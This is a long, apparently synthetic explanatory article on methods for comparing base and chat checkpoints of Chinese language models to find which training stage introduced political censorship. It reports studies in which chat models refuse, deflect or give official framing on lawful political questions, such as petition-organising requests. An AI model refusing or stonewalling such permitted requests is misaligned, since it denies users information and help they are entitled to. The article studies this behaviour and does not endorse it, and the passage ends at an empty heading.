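# Comparing base and chat versions of a language model to find where censorship was introduced

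## What are base and chat checkpoints, and where can censorship enter?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Developers train a model in stages and save the weights along the way, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. The base checkpoint is saved after pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge text corpus. It continues whatever text it is given and has not been tuned to act as an assistant. The chat checkpoint, which many developers label "instruct", is the same model after further tuning to follow instructions and answer users. All tuning after the base checkpoint is called post-training.

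Some developers, including several large Chinese ones, publish both checkpoints, so the two can be compared. A chat model from China may decline to say what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, or may answer in the government's own terms. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model learned this from censored text or from the later training that made it an assistant. If the base checkpoint continues a sentence about the events with an account of the shootings, but the chat checkpoint declines to discuss them, the later training probably introduced the refusal. Few direct comparisons of this kind have been published. Most of the evidence concerns Chinese models with downloadable weights, with Western models as controls, and much of it comes from related tests that address the same question indirectly.

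### From the corpus to the chat window

Censorship can appear in a model's output as a refusal to address the question, or as official framing, where the answer presents a government's position or vocabulary without attribution. The least visible form is a knowledge gap, a fact the model cannot produce or recognise because its training text included too little about it or nothing at all.

Gaps in the training data can begin before a developer does anything, because censors have already removed material from the Chinese web by the time a crawler reaches it. The political scientists Pan and Xu point out in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) that decades of deletion have left some kinds of information, such as reports of collective action, largely absent from Chinese digital text. A model trained on an unfiltered copy of this web would still have gaps.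 The company then does its own filtering, using keyword lists and classifiers and excluding whole sites. The resulting gap may well be uneven, since an event can be missing from the Chinese part of a corpus but well covered in the English part. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues also argue in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026) that the volume of training text makes it effectively impossible to exclude everything objectionable.

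During pretraining, the model learns the statistical patterns of the text that remains in its corpus. This stage doesn't specifically train it to refuse users, although it can reproduce a passage in which somebody declines to comment. Pretraining can, however, bias the model toward an official framing. If state media supply most of the passages about Xinjiang in a corpus, the most likely continuation of a sentence about Xinjiang will use their vocabulary. A developer could strengthen this bias by repeating chosen sources more often. A base checkpoint can therefore reproduce official framing even if nobody instructed it to follow an official position.

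Mid-training is a late part of pretraining that uses selected text, often synthetic or instruction-like, and developers usually complete it before they publish the base checkpoint. Most of the synthetic text is written by another language model. If that model was a censored chat model, its refusals and stock phrases can enter the corpus, and the base checkpoint can learn them. A refusal from a base checkpoint may therefore come from synthetic text rather than from the web.

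Post-training commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on example prompts paired with the desired answers. Some examples can show an assistant declining a political question or giving the approved account. This training typically shows up as refusals with recurring wording. It can teach a model to withhold a fact without removing the fact from the weights. Comparing the checkpoints is therefore useful, because the base checkpoint may still supply the date and place that the chat checkpoint will not give.

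Preference training and reinforcement learning come next. People or a scoring model grade alternative answers, and training shifts the weights towards the kind that scores well. Ablove and colleagues describe this as the step that aligns a model with its makers' security and content preferences. If graders mark down both criticism of the Communist Party and unhelpfulness, the highest-scoring answer is likely to be fluent but leave out the criticism. Such an answer can look just like framing that the model learned from state media in pretraining.

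The last layer is the service filter, software outside the weights that blocks prompts to a hosted model or its answers. *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* (Yu, 2024), an early account, describes a keyword filter that reacts to the names of Party leaders and topics such as Taiwan, then forces the user to restart the conversation. The signs of such a filter are canned messages and answers that vanish from the screen.

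A trace of censorship does not show which stage introduced it. When Pan and Xu asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, one Chinese model described a Japanese scientist. The model may have learned almost nothing about Liu in pretraining, or later tuning may have taught it to substitute something else. Pan and Xu note that completely wrong answers can come from content filtering as well as from thin training data. If the base checkpoint completed a sentence about Liu with his Nobel Prize, that would rule out the simplest version of the first explanation.

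### What Chinese rules ask of the corpus and of the answers

Chinese regulation gives developers a reason to act at both ends of this chain. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. According to Pan and Xu, Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before public launch. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing. The Measures also hold companies responsible for the lawfulness of their training data and require them to prevent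 illegal content by screening and by retraining their models.

In February 2024, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it. Providers that file under the Measures should assess themselves against the document and submit a report of the assessment. It lists 31 "safety risks", including subversion, harm to the image of the state, pornography, age discrimination and copyright infringement. Its definition of training data includes pretraining input, so its corpus rules apply to the text used to train a base checkpoint.

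| Object of the check | Sample | Pass mark in TC260-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training text, before collection and again afterwards | Not specified | At most 5% "illegal and unhealthy information" |
| Whole corpus, by hand | At least 4,000 random items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Whole corpus, by keywords and classifiers | At least 10% of the corpus | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
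| Model answers to risk questions | At least 1,000 questions for each of three methods | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 5% rule applies to whole sources. If a news site exceeds the limit, developers must drop its weather reports along with its commentary, so the rule could create gaps well beyond politics. TC260 also forbids using any information that Chinese cybersecurity law requires to be blocked. However, a corpus can still pass if four of every hundred items in the manual sample contain a listed risk, and the list is so broad that the pass rate doesn't show how much text about any single event survived. Researchers can't deduce a knowledge gap from the standard, so they have to test the model for one.

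The two refusal tests create competing pressures. The questions that a model should not refuse must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other things, so a model that declined everything touching Chinese politics would fail. It has to answer some of these questions while avoiding anything that harms the image of the state, and the easiest way to do both is to answer in official terms. This is an inference from the incentives. The text does not prescribe official wording, though its instruction that providers guide the model towards "positive" content comes close.

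The same TC260 document defines "model-generated content" as what the model outputs directly, before any other processing. Under that definition, a provider could not pass the content test with a filter alone, because the model itself would have to produce compliant output. When monitoring of a live service reveals a problem, the document calls for targeted instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are both forms of post-training. This is a decent reason to expect much of the censorship in post-training, though regulators' requirements are only weak evidence of what a given company did.

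GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that builds on TC260-003, took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). It keeps the 5%, 96%, 98% and 90% figures, but its section on training data omits the ban on blocked information. According to CSET's introduction to the translation, it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the competition among Chinese developers and how quickly they release models. A companion standard from the same two agencies covers only pretraining and fine-tuning data. When CSET translated the draft, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, it had found no public full text of the final version.

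There is some sign that the corpus rules have an effect. In 2025 the CAC reported that, during a campaign against AI misuse in Beijing, the local developer BaiChuan had "stopped using questionable data sources" and drawn up strict standards for web crawling (the translation is Pan and Xu's). In the same passage, the CAC credited two other companies, 360 and DeepInsight Technology, with blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately. It is unclear from the passage what made BaiChuan's sources questionable, and the phrase could refer to pirated or private material as easily as to political material. Still, the regulator counted changes to the corpus as compliance, so one cannot assume that censorship pressure falls only on the finished assistant.

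Chinese regulators continued to scrutinize training data in 2026. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported that a new campaign would examine the security of training datasets, among other matters. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* reported that nine illegal open-source datasets were taken down in the first phase. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), a September notice on the second phase, credits the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot with strict review of raw corpus content. The English version, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), describes the reviewed material as "training and output content". The second phase's stated targets were false information, vulgar and violent content, impersonation and harm to minors,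 so none of this proves that training text was purged for political reasons.

According to GMT8 Press (2025), a draft rule on human-like AI companions would require providers to use datasets that conform to core socialist values in pretraining as well as in later tuning. Such a requirement could introduce official framing directly into a base checkpoint, so a finding about a base checkpoint from 2024 may not hold for its successor.

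### Why the tests need downloaded weights

Asking a Chinese chatbot about Tiananmen in a browser gives a result that is hard to interpret, because the model may have written an answer that the user never saw. Ablove and colleagues measured how often this happens. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, to five services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. A script typed every question into the web page five times, as a person would. The researchers decrypted the traffic between the browser and the server to compare what the server sent with what the page displayed.

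Of the 240 question versions, Baidu-Chat blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. All five services sometimes blocked the question before any answer began and sometimes blocked the answer, and three also blocked after a web search had returned its results. When asked in English who the leader of China is, the model behind Qwen named Xi Jinping. The server sent that answer to the browser, but the page showed a content security warning instead. Blocked answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as complete ones, so the models had almost finished replying when the filter blocked them.

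A block can also pass for a refusal, which is a worse problem for anyone studying the model. DeepSeek's page displayed blocked questions without a warning, so Ablove and colleagues needed the network traffic to tell these blocks from refusals the model had learned. Doubao cut off its answers with an apology that reads as part of the reply. A tester who counted apologies on these pages would wrongly attribute the filter's blocks to the model's weights. Four of the services blocked the question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 at the input stage in both forms of Chinese, and did the same with a question about "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June. Testing these hosted services therefore doesn't reveal what the model would have written on the topic people try most often.

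Repeating the queries does not resolve this either. Input blocks were nearly always stable across runs, but only 29 of the 349 queries whose answers were blocked at least once had them blocked in all five runs. Web search adds an error in the other direction because it can hide gaps in a model's knowledge. The researchers ran every service with search on, and a model that can read search results may answer a question its own weights contain very little about.

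Yu had earlier compared versions of Chinese models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish weights, with the same companies' services in China. In Chinese, the Baichuan model on Hugging Face wrote that political interests may affect how the law is applied in China, while the company's web version answered that courts exercise judicial power independently. DeepSeek gave pro-government answers in both places. A difference between the two settings suggests that the cause is the filter or a different version of the model behind the website. Agreement suggests that the behaviour comes from the weights, but doesn't show whether pretraining or post-training put it there.

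Using downloaded weights keeps the company's filter out of the experiment. The tester runs the model on their own machine, decides exactly what text goes in, and can read the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, including tokens it would rarely print. A programming interface is less suitable because the model still runs on a company's servers, where a filter may act. Chat services have the same problem, and they offer a model tuned for conversation, while the comparison also needs the base checkpoint. Results from downloaded weights apply to the published version, which may differ from the one the company is serving at the time.

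### What is at stake for someone who builds on the base checkpoint

A tester who has both sets of weights can examine how much of the chat checkpoint's censorship was already in the base checkpoint and how much post-training added. The answer matters a good deal to developers who train their own assistants from the base checkpoint, though it makes little difference to people who only use the finished chatbot. Pan and Xu, who found markedly higher refusal rates in Chinese models than in others, warn that companies outside China could unintentionally spread censorship by building on Chinese models. They cite concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen.

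A developer who builds a new assistant from the base checkpoint avoids most of the censorship introduced in post-training, and their own training examples determine how the assistant handles Tiananmen or Taiwan. But the assistant inherits any censorship that came from the pretraining corpus. It may answer every question politely and at length while omitting an event or using a ministry's phrasing in place of a description, and no refusal will alert anyone to the problem. To fix this, the developer has to find out what is missing and train the model on new text about it.

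## How is the same sensitive question put to both checkpoints?

A chat checkpoint treats "What happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989?" as a request and either answers or declines. On the web, a question like this often appears in an exam paper or a list of essay topics, so a base checkpoint may well continue it with another question, perhaps about the students' demands. That output is neither an answer nor a refusal, so it doesn't show whether the model is censored.

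The chat checkpoint has the opposite problem, because its developers tuned it on text in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers for the start and end of each turn. Without those markers, it may behave differently from the assistant that people use. An identical prompt can therefore be an easier test for one checkpoint than for the other. But if the tester adapts the prompt to each checkpoint, a difference between the answers may come from the wording rather than the training. Every test design has one of these problems, and the better designs measure how much it affects the results.

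### Prompt formats and what each one biases

The best prompt for a base checkpoint is an unfinished sentence, such as "In June 1989, the protests in Tiananmen Square ended when". However, its wording influences the completion. A prompt containing "massacre" steers the model towards text by people who use that word, while "the political turmoil between spring and summer 1989", the official Chinese phrase, steers it towards state media. Prompts should avoid both vocabularies or come in matched versions, one for each. An unfinished sentence also leaves little room for a refusal, so a base checkpoint tested only this way will have a refusal rate near zero, whatever its training text contained.

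Studies on other subjects have handled wording in opposite ways. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which tests whether 41 models can track what a character in a story believes, gave base and instruct models the same completion prompt to hold the wording constant. Because this might put the instruct models at a disadvantage, the study then retested all 21 of them with a question in each model's own template. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gave base models a statement to complete and instruct models a direct question. Each model then had a task it could do, but a difference between base and instruct models could come from either the training or the phrasing.

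One compromise is a question-and-answer transcript, in which the tester writes the question after a plain label, adds a label for the answer, and lets the model continue. Both checkpoints can read this as ordinary text, but the labels still suggest a genre. "Teacher" and "Student" suggest a textbook, and "Assistant" may lead a base checkpoint to imitate chatbot transcripts from the web, including their refusals. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used a similar plain prefix, "Answer the following question", after chat-formatted prompts produced gibberish from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The chat version kept its template, so the comparison mixed the effect of post-training with the handling of the template, as the paper acknowledges. It suggests worked examples in a matched format as a cleaner method.

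Worked examples are a few solved questions placed in the prompt before the real one. They show a base checkpoint that an answer should follow and roughly how long it should be. *CLEVA* (2023), an evaluation platform for Chinese-language models, found that models without instruction tuning gain more from such examples than tuned ones. But two frank example answers about other governments' abuses would also encourage frankness about China, and a single example refusal would teach the model to refuse. It is safer to take the examples from non-political subjects and use the same ones before every question.

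Worked examples can also make a model less accurate. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested four small models on school science questions. Under one wording, Llama-3.2-3B answered 88% correctly with no examples and 37% with two solved examples written into the prompt. When the same two examples appeared as earlier turns of a chat, it answered 90% correctly. Falcon3-3B barely changed. A chat checkpoint that reacted like the Llama model would give wrong answers about Tiananmen because of the prompt format rather than censorship.

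The remaining option is to use the chat template on both checkpoints. This makes the prompts identical but can produce gibberish from a base checkpoint that has never learned the markers. It is more useful to compare results with and without the template. *As a Language Model* (2026) does this with base and instruct models to separate what is in the weights from the effect of the chat format. If a chat checkpoint declines a question in its template but answers it as a plain transcript, the chat markers help trigger the refusal, though it still comes from the weights because no filter is involved. A tester who used only the transcript would miss this refusal.

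The choice between reasonable templates can change the results a lot. *Mind Your Format* (2024) varied the template for 19 base models and found that even for the largest ones, the standard deviation of the scores reached 35% of the mean. The study used ordinary tasks and older models, so the figure may not carry over to political questions, but it is a good reason to use several templates per question and publish the spread of results.

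In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, the closest published precedent for this comparison, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven matched pairs of base and chat checkpoints on disputes between countries. The base checkpoints received a raw prompt. The chat checkpoints received their template and, to reduce refusals, an extra sentence acknowledging that both sides had valid perspectives but asking for a choice anyway. To check whether the extra sentence mattered, Bladon and Bent removed it from the chat prompts and, separately, added it to the base prompts, for Qwen and Mistral. The difference between the checkpoints was above 2 for both models and changed by at most 0.31, so the sentence could not explain the result. Researchers studying censorship could run the same check on their own prompts with little effort. They could also give both checkpoints a plain transcript, in addition to using the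 format that suits each. A difference that appears under both arrangements is much harder to attribute to the prompt.

### Reading yes or no from token probabilities

A tester can avoid some of the trouble with free text by asking the model to judge a statement and reading the probabilities of its next token. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, used this method on statements about Taiwan and the events of 1989. Ko, who sits in Taiwan's legislature, was comparing chat models with copies that other people had edited to stop them refusing, but the measure works equally well on a base and a chat checkpoint:

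P(yes) = m_yes / (m_yes + m_no)

Here m_yes is the total probability of the tokens that begin a "yes" answer, in English or Chinese, and m_no is the total for "no". Ko computed both totals from the 20 most likely tokens. If a model assigns 0.45 to the yes tokens, 0.15 to the no tokens and 0.40 to everything else, P(yes) is 0.75. This measure distinguishes a model that is nearly undecided from one that is certain. It can also detect a leaning in a model that would decline to write a paragraph on the subject.

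The fraction doesn't show how much total probability the model put on yes and no. A model with 0.0003 on yes and 0.0001 on no also scores 0.75, although it was almost certainly going to write something else. Every result should therefore be reported with the sum m_yes + m_no. In Ko's tests, this sum averaged at least 0.98 for each model, and the lowest value on any single prompt was 0.55. Bladon and Bent made the same check with models that had to choose between A and B. They found that the base checkpoint of Mistral 7B put only 0.0004 on the two letters in English, while the other six base checkpoints put at least 0.99 on them.

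A low share of probability on A and B doesn't necessarily indicate reluctance. The chat version of GLM 4 put almost all its probability on a line break, because its tuning had trained it to start answers on a new line. When Bladon and Bent supplied the line break themselves, the share on A and B rose from about 3 in 100 million to above 0.9. Yi's chat version often began with an opening bracket. Correcting for this reversed the apparent effect of post-training on the model, so a tester who scored the first token without looking at it would have reported the opposite finding.

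A model may also become more likely to say yes whatever the statement. In one of Ko's pairs, built on NVIDIA's Bolt model, the edited copy was more likely than the original to agree in Traditional Chinese that Taiwan is a country (0.51 against 0.22), and also that it is part of the People's Republic of China (0.60 against 0.42). Ko's full study, which used opposed statements in three phrasings each, did not support the impression from the pilot that the edit had exposed a hidden leaning towards Beijing. In the pilot, Ko had asked each question once and recorded only the most likely answer, which flipped from no to yes on the second question. Ko therefore subtracts the average P(yes) for one position from the average P(yes) for the opposite position, which largely cancels out a general tendency to agree. Chat training could plausibly change a base checkpoint's tendency to agree in the same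 way.

The wording of the statement also affects the measurement. In Simplified Chinese, the original Bolt model agreed with probability 0.91 that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the probability fell to 0.23.

If the software does not report probabilities, the tester can draw many answers and count them instead. Ko found that counts from 20 draws per prompt correlated at 0.98 with the exact probabilities across 396 prompts.

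Even a well-made yes/no test measures only whether a model accepts a proposition the tester supplies. A model may confirm that the army fired on civilians and still leave this out when asked what happened. The strength of a model's leaning can also change when it answers more openly. Bladon and Bent scored leaning in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of one answer over the other. When they let the chat models write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, six of the seven still leaned the same way. But Qwen's score in favour of China fell from 2.91 (odds of about 18 to 1) to 0.84 (a little over 2 to 1), and GLM's went from almost neutral (−0.10) to −2.47.

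### Coding refusal, official framing and factual error

Open-ended answers need a codebook written before anyone sees the output. It should record refusal, official framing and factual error separately, because one answer can contain more than one of them. It also needs a code for text that drifts away from the question, which base checkpoints often produce. Counting this text as refusal makes the base checkpoint look censored, while counting it as an answer free of official framing makes the checkpoint look more candid than it is.

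Refusals are the easiest to recognise, but a model can also withhold help without refusing. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked chat models for help with lawful political activities such as organising a petition. Chinese-developed models deflected in 2% of their English answers and 23% of their Chinese answers, either by pointing the user to official channels or by hedging so much that they gave no real help. The coding of the Chinese answers is still preliminary. Counting only refusals would have made the models look considerably more helpful in Chinese than they were.

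Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by a provider's service filter as refusals, which a comparison of checkpoints should not do. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that the company behind Kimi K3 blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China at its API, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3 Max returned error messages when asked "Is Taiwan a country?".

For official framing, the coder has to decide whether the model adopts a term or only quotes it. Ko searched the answers for the official names of the 1989 protests, such as "counter-revolutionary riot", and then read every match. The Bolt models always attributed the names to the Chinese government or its hardliners, while the Qwen models used them in their own voice, a difference that a keyword count would have missed. This is harder to judge with a base checkpoint, because the model may be writing what looks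 like a news agency report, in which the voice is an imagined journalist's. Coders can apply the same rule, but they should note the genre.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) graded framing from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (Communist Party talking points that deny established facts), with 0 for a refusal. Refusals have to be left out of the average, because otherwise a model that refused half the questions and answered the rest with propaganda would score 2.5, about the same as one with a mild lean.

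Identifying factual errors requires an answer key with dates, places and a range for disputed figures. A separate scheme by Frank has different categories for the wrong event, the wrong date, generic filler, garbled text, evasion and refusal. These distinctions are useful because a wrong date may only show that the model is small, while a fluent account of a different event could come from a knowledge gap or from training to change the subject.

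Ideally the coders don't know which checkpoint wrote an answer, though base output is often recognisable from its style. Liu and colleagues used two AI reviewers and checked their agreed codes against human coders on 480 answers. The AI codes matched the human ones at 0.94 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the two humans matched each other at 0.89. These scores are very good for refusals, but framing takes finer judgement, and Frank found that AI judges report political evasion too often.

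### Repeated answers and the language of the prompt

A single answer is one sample from the range of answers a model could give. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, argue that a model has no single political position, only patterns of answers that depend on the wording, the role it is asked to play and the decoding settings. The main setting is temperature, which controls how often the model picks something other than its most likely next token. Aldahoul and colleagues used temperature 0 and got nearly the same answers each time they repeated a query. This makes results easy to reproduce, but it can also make a model that is split 55 to 45 between two answers appear to have only one.

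For each open question, Ko collected the most likely answer and two random draws at temperature 0.7. A comparison of checkpoints should use the same settings for both, preferably at more than one temperature, because a temperature that gives a chat checkpoint's answers some variety can make a base checkpoint's answers incoherent. Repeated answers to one prompt should be averaged before the prompts are compared, since twenty answers about Tiananmen improve the estimate for that question but are not evidence about twenty topics.

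Language can matter more than anything else in the prompt. The Bolt model agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with probability 0.91 when the sentence was in the Simplified characters used in mainland China, 0.06 when it was in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan, and 0.03 when it was in English. Ko converted the Chinese text character by character, so its content was the same in both scripts. A tester who used "Chinese" prompts without specifying the script could have gotten either 0.91 or 0.06.

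A base checkpoint can also be sensitive to language. In Bladon and Bent's tests, all seven base checkpoints moved towards China when the prompt was in Chinese, by between 0.06 and 0.81 log-odds. Subtracting an English base result from a Chinese chat result would attribute this language effect to post-training. Both checkpoints therefore need the same prompts in each language, and the results being subtracted must be in the same language. Bladon and Bent also translated each scenario in full, since a Chinese question attached to an English story tests a mixture of the two languages.

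### Matched control prompts

A chat checkpoint that declines a question about Tibet may decline all questions about contested politics. Matched control prompts, which have the same form and difficulty but cover uncensored topics, show how much of its behaviour is general. In InfoOps Bench, which tests whether models will help spread political claims, Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of requests involving claims critical of China but only 70% of benign requests, so its caution was not specific to China. Without the benign requests, the missing 17% could have been mistaken for censorship.

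The tightest control prompts differ from the sensitive prompt by only a few words. Liu and colleagues wrote requests about lawful political activity in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. Chinese-developed chat models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of the foreign ones and 28.5% of the fictional ones. The fictional version tested whether unfamiliar place names alone cause refusals, and they made little difference. American models also refused more when the setting was China, rejecting 22.9% of those requests and almost none of the others, so this kind of gap is not unique to Chinese developers. A study of a Chinese model therefore needs a Western pair of checkpoints for comparison as well as control prompts.

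For historical events such as the Tiananmen shootings, testers can't create a control prompt just by changing the country's name, because the same event didn't happen elsewhere. Frank instead pairs each sensitive prompt with a Western parallel, such as the Kent State shootings of 1970, when National Guard soldiers killed four students at a protest in Ohio. Kent State was a similar event on a much smaller scale, and a Chinese training corpus probably doesn't cover the two equally. For questions of fact, testers could choose control events based on how well documented they are in the prompt's language, to avoid mistaking ordinary gaps in a model's knowledge for censorship.

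Controls can also be too easy. On Ko's statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, every model scored between 0.92 and 0.99 out of 1 in every script. These scores rule out a general weakness in Simplified Chinese, but they are too close to the maximum to show whether a model handles difficult questions worse in one script than in another.

An audit of DeepSeek shows how much the choice of controls matters. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from the archive of China Digital Times, which preserves articles censored in China. Each topic had at least one suppressed article. They prompted DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese, through DeepSeek's API at temperature 1.3, with "Please comment on this social issue in China", followed by the topic. The baseline prompt omitted "in China".

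But the topics also changed. The baseline consisted of 20 subjects the researchers hand-picked because they were unrelated to China and unlikely to trigger censorship, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II, the 2023 wildfires on Maui and "Florida Man". A difference between the two sets could therefore come from the mention of China, the topic's sensitivity or its obscurity. A cleaner version would keep a general topic, such as factory safety, and change only the country, but this is impossible for many of the 646 topics because they are specific Chinese events.

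Qiu and colleagues found that 12 sensitive topics produced an error message or an empty reply. On another 72, the model's visible reasoning contained some of the topic's keywords but its final answer contained none. Neither result occurred on the baseline topics, but even if about 11% of baseline answers were liable to lose their keywords, a set of 20 would show no cases about one time in ten. A finer score, based on the share of keywords that survived into the answer, did differ significantly between the two sets. The audit supports the claim that DeepSeek treated these topics differently, but it can't show at which stage the difference arose because it didn't include a base checkpoint. Qiu and colleagues call DeepSeek-V3 a "base model", but they asked it to write answers from R1's reasoning, so this was probably V3's chat version.

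### The added effect

With two checkpoints and two kinds of prompt there are four rates, and the added effect combines them:

added effect = (chat sensitive − chat control) − (base sensitive − base control)

The subtraction in each bracket removes behavior that a checkpoint shows equally on sensitive and control prompts, including general caution and, if the controls are good, difficulty handling the format. The outer subtraction removes the difference between sensitive and control prompts that already existed before chat training.

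Liu and colleagues made the same kind of calculation but compared developers' countries instead of training stages. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones, but this figure fell to −0.9 when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Comparing two checkpoints of one model avoids this dependence on which companies are in the sample.

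The following numbers are invented, with 100 prompts in each cell and one answer to each prompt.

| Invented example | Base, sensitive | Base, control | Chat, sensitive | Chat, control | Added effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 3 | 46 | 6 | 39 points |
| Answers with official framing | 18 | 8 | 30 | 9 | 11 points |

The refusal gap is 40 points (46 − 6) in the chat checkpoint and 1 point (4 − 3) in the base checkpoint, so almost all of the topic-specific refusal, 39 points, appeared after the base checkpoint. The gap in official framing is 21 points in the chat checkpoint and 10 in the base checkpoint, so chat training added 11 points. A developer who built a new assistant from this base checkpoint would keep roughly half of the framing gap but almost none of the refusal gap.

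The refusal result is more certain than the framing result. If the prompts are independent, the 95% margin of error for the added effect is about 12 points either way for refusals and 14 for framing. The refusal effect is then between 27 and 51 points, which is large even at the low end. The framing effect is between −3 and 25, so a hundred prompts per cell are too few to show that chat training added any framing. Four times as many prompts would halve the margin. Analysing the results prompt by prompt may also narrow it, because both checkpoints received the same questions. Frank had the same problem with small sets, where apparent effects in a screen of 8 prompts disappeared with 32.

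Refusals also distort the framing figures. The chat checkpoint refused 46 of the 100 sensitive prompts and gave answers with official framing to 30. A user who asks a sensitive question therefore receives official framing 30% of the time, but 56% of the 54 answers it gave have that framing. If the tester counts only answered prompts in all four cells, the added effect for framing rises from 11 points to about 35, mostly because the denominator is smaller.

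The 54 answered prompts are not a random sample. Chat training may have taught the model to refuse the questions on which the base checkpoint was most candid, or those on which it already followed the official line, and we can't tell which from the totals. Of the 30 framed answers, as many as 18 could be on prompts that the base checkpoint also framed, or none could be, so chat training introduced official framing on between 12 and 30 prompts. A table that tracks each prompt from one checkpoint to the other would give the exact number. Publishing that table with both percentages is better than choosing one percentage.

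The formula also treats the effects of pretraining and post-training as quantities that add up, and they may not.

### Four possible outcomes

For any one behaviour, such as refusal or official framing, the comparison has four possible outcomes. Each has an obvious explanation and at least one other that the tester should try to rule out.

The most important case here is a behaviour that appears in the chat checkpoint but not in the base checkpoint. Bladon and Bent state that they cannot tell whether post-training created a bias or made an existing one visible to their test. Even if post-training did create the behaviour, it may have been unintended. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) points out that comparing base and instruct models cannot by itself separate a deliberately installed behaviour from any other effect of post-training. For instance,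 general training in caution might make a model avoid Chinese politics along with many other topics, although matched controls should catch most of that.

| Base checkpoint | Chat checkpoint | Tempting reading | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Present | Post-training introduced the censorship | The base checkpoint had the same leaning, but the prompt format did not bring it out; or the behaviour is a side effect of training for another purpose |
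| Present | Present | The pretraining corpus caused it, and post-training left it alone | Chat-style text entered the base checkpoint during mid-training; or the worked examples prompted the behaviour in the base checkpoint |
| Present | Absent | Post-training removed the censorship | Refusals replaced the framed answers; or the chat checkpoint learned a neutral tone while the missing facts stayed missing |
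| Absent | Absent | The weights are free of censorship | The prompts were too mild or in the wrong language; or the coders looked for refusals and missed omissions |

"Present" and "absent" depend on a threshold that someone has to choose. In the invented example, refusals belong in the first row and official framing in the second, but the table can't show whether official framing doubled.

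## What have comparisons of model answers found?

Most published tests of Chinese models cover only the chat version. In a few, researchers try to infer the cause of its behaviour by comparing models, languages and topics. One of the clearest tests of both the base and chat versions is about American politics.

### Chinese and American chat models on the same questions

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese chat models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole edition in 2015. Each model received every question in 100 separate conversations, in a new random order each time, although Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, had fewer than 100.

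When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. Refusal rates for the American models ranged from 0% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to 2.8% for Llama2-uncensored.

A program marked answers as refusals if they were under 100 characters long and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". Its labels matched human judgement more than 90% of the time. But the list of phrases also includes "I do not know" and "I do not have", so the refusal rates may include some short answers where the model lacked information, for example about a dissident.

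The Chinese models also wrote shorter answers when they did answer, and between 8% and 22% of their answers were completely wrong, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. When Pan and Xu asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist. In an answer about internet censorship, a Chinese model wrote that the government manages the internet according to law, but didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

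The model that refused most often did not make the most errors. Among the four Chinese models, BaiChuan had the lowest rate of completely wrong answers and DeepSeek had the highest. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about political figures in the six official UN languages. They found a similar split, in which models typically either refused or left out key facts, but rarely did both.

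### Can training data explain the gap?

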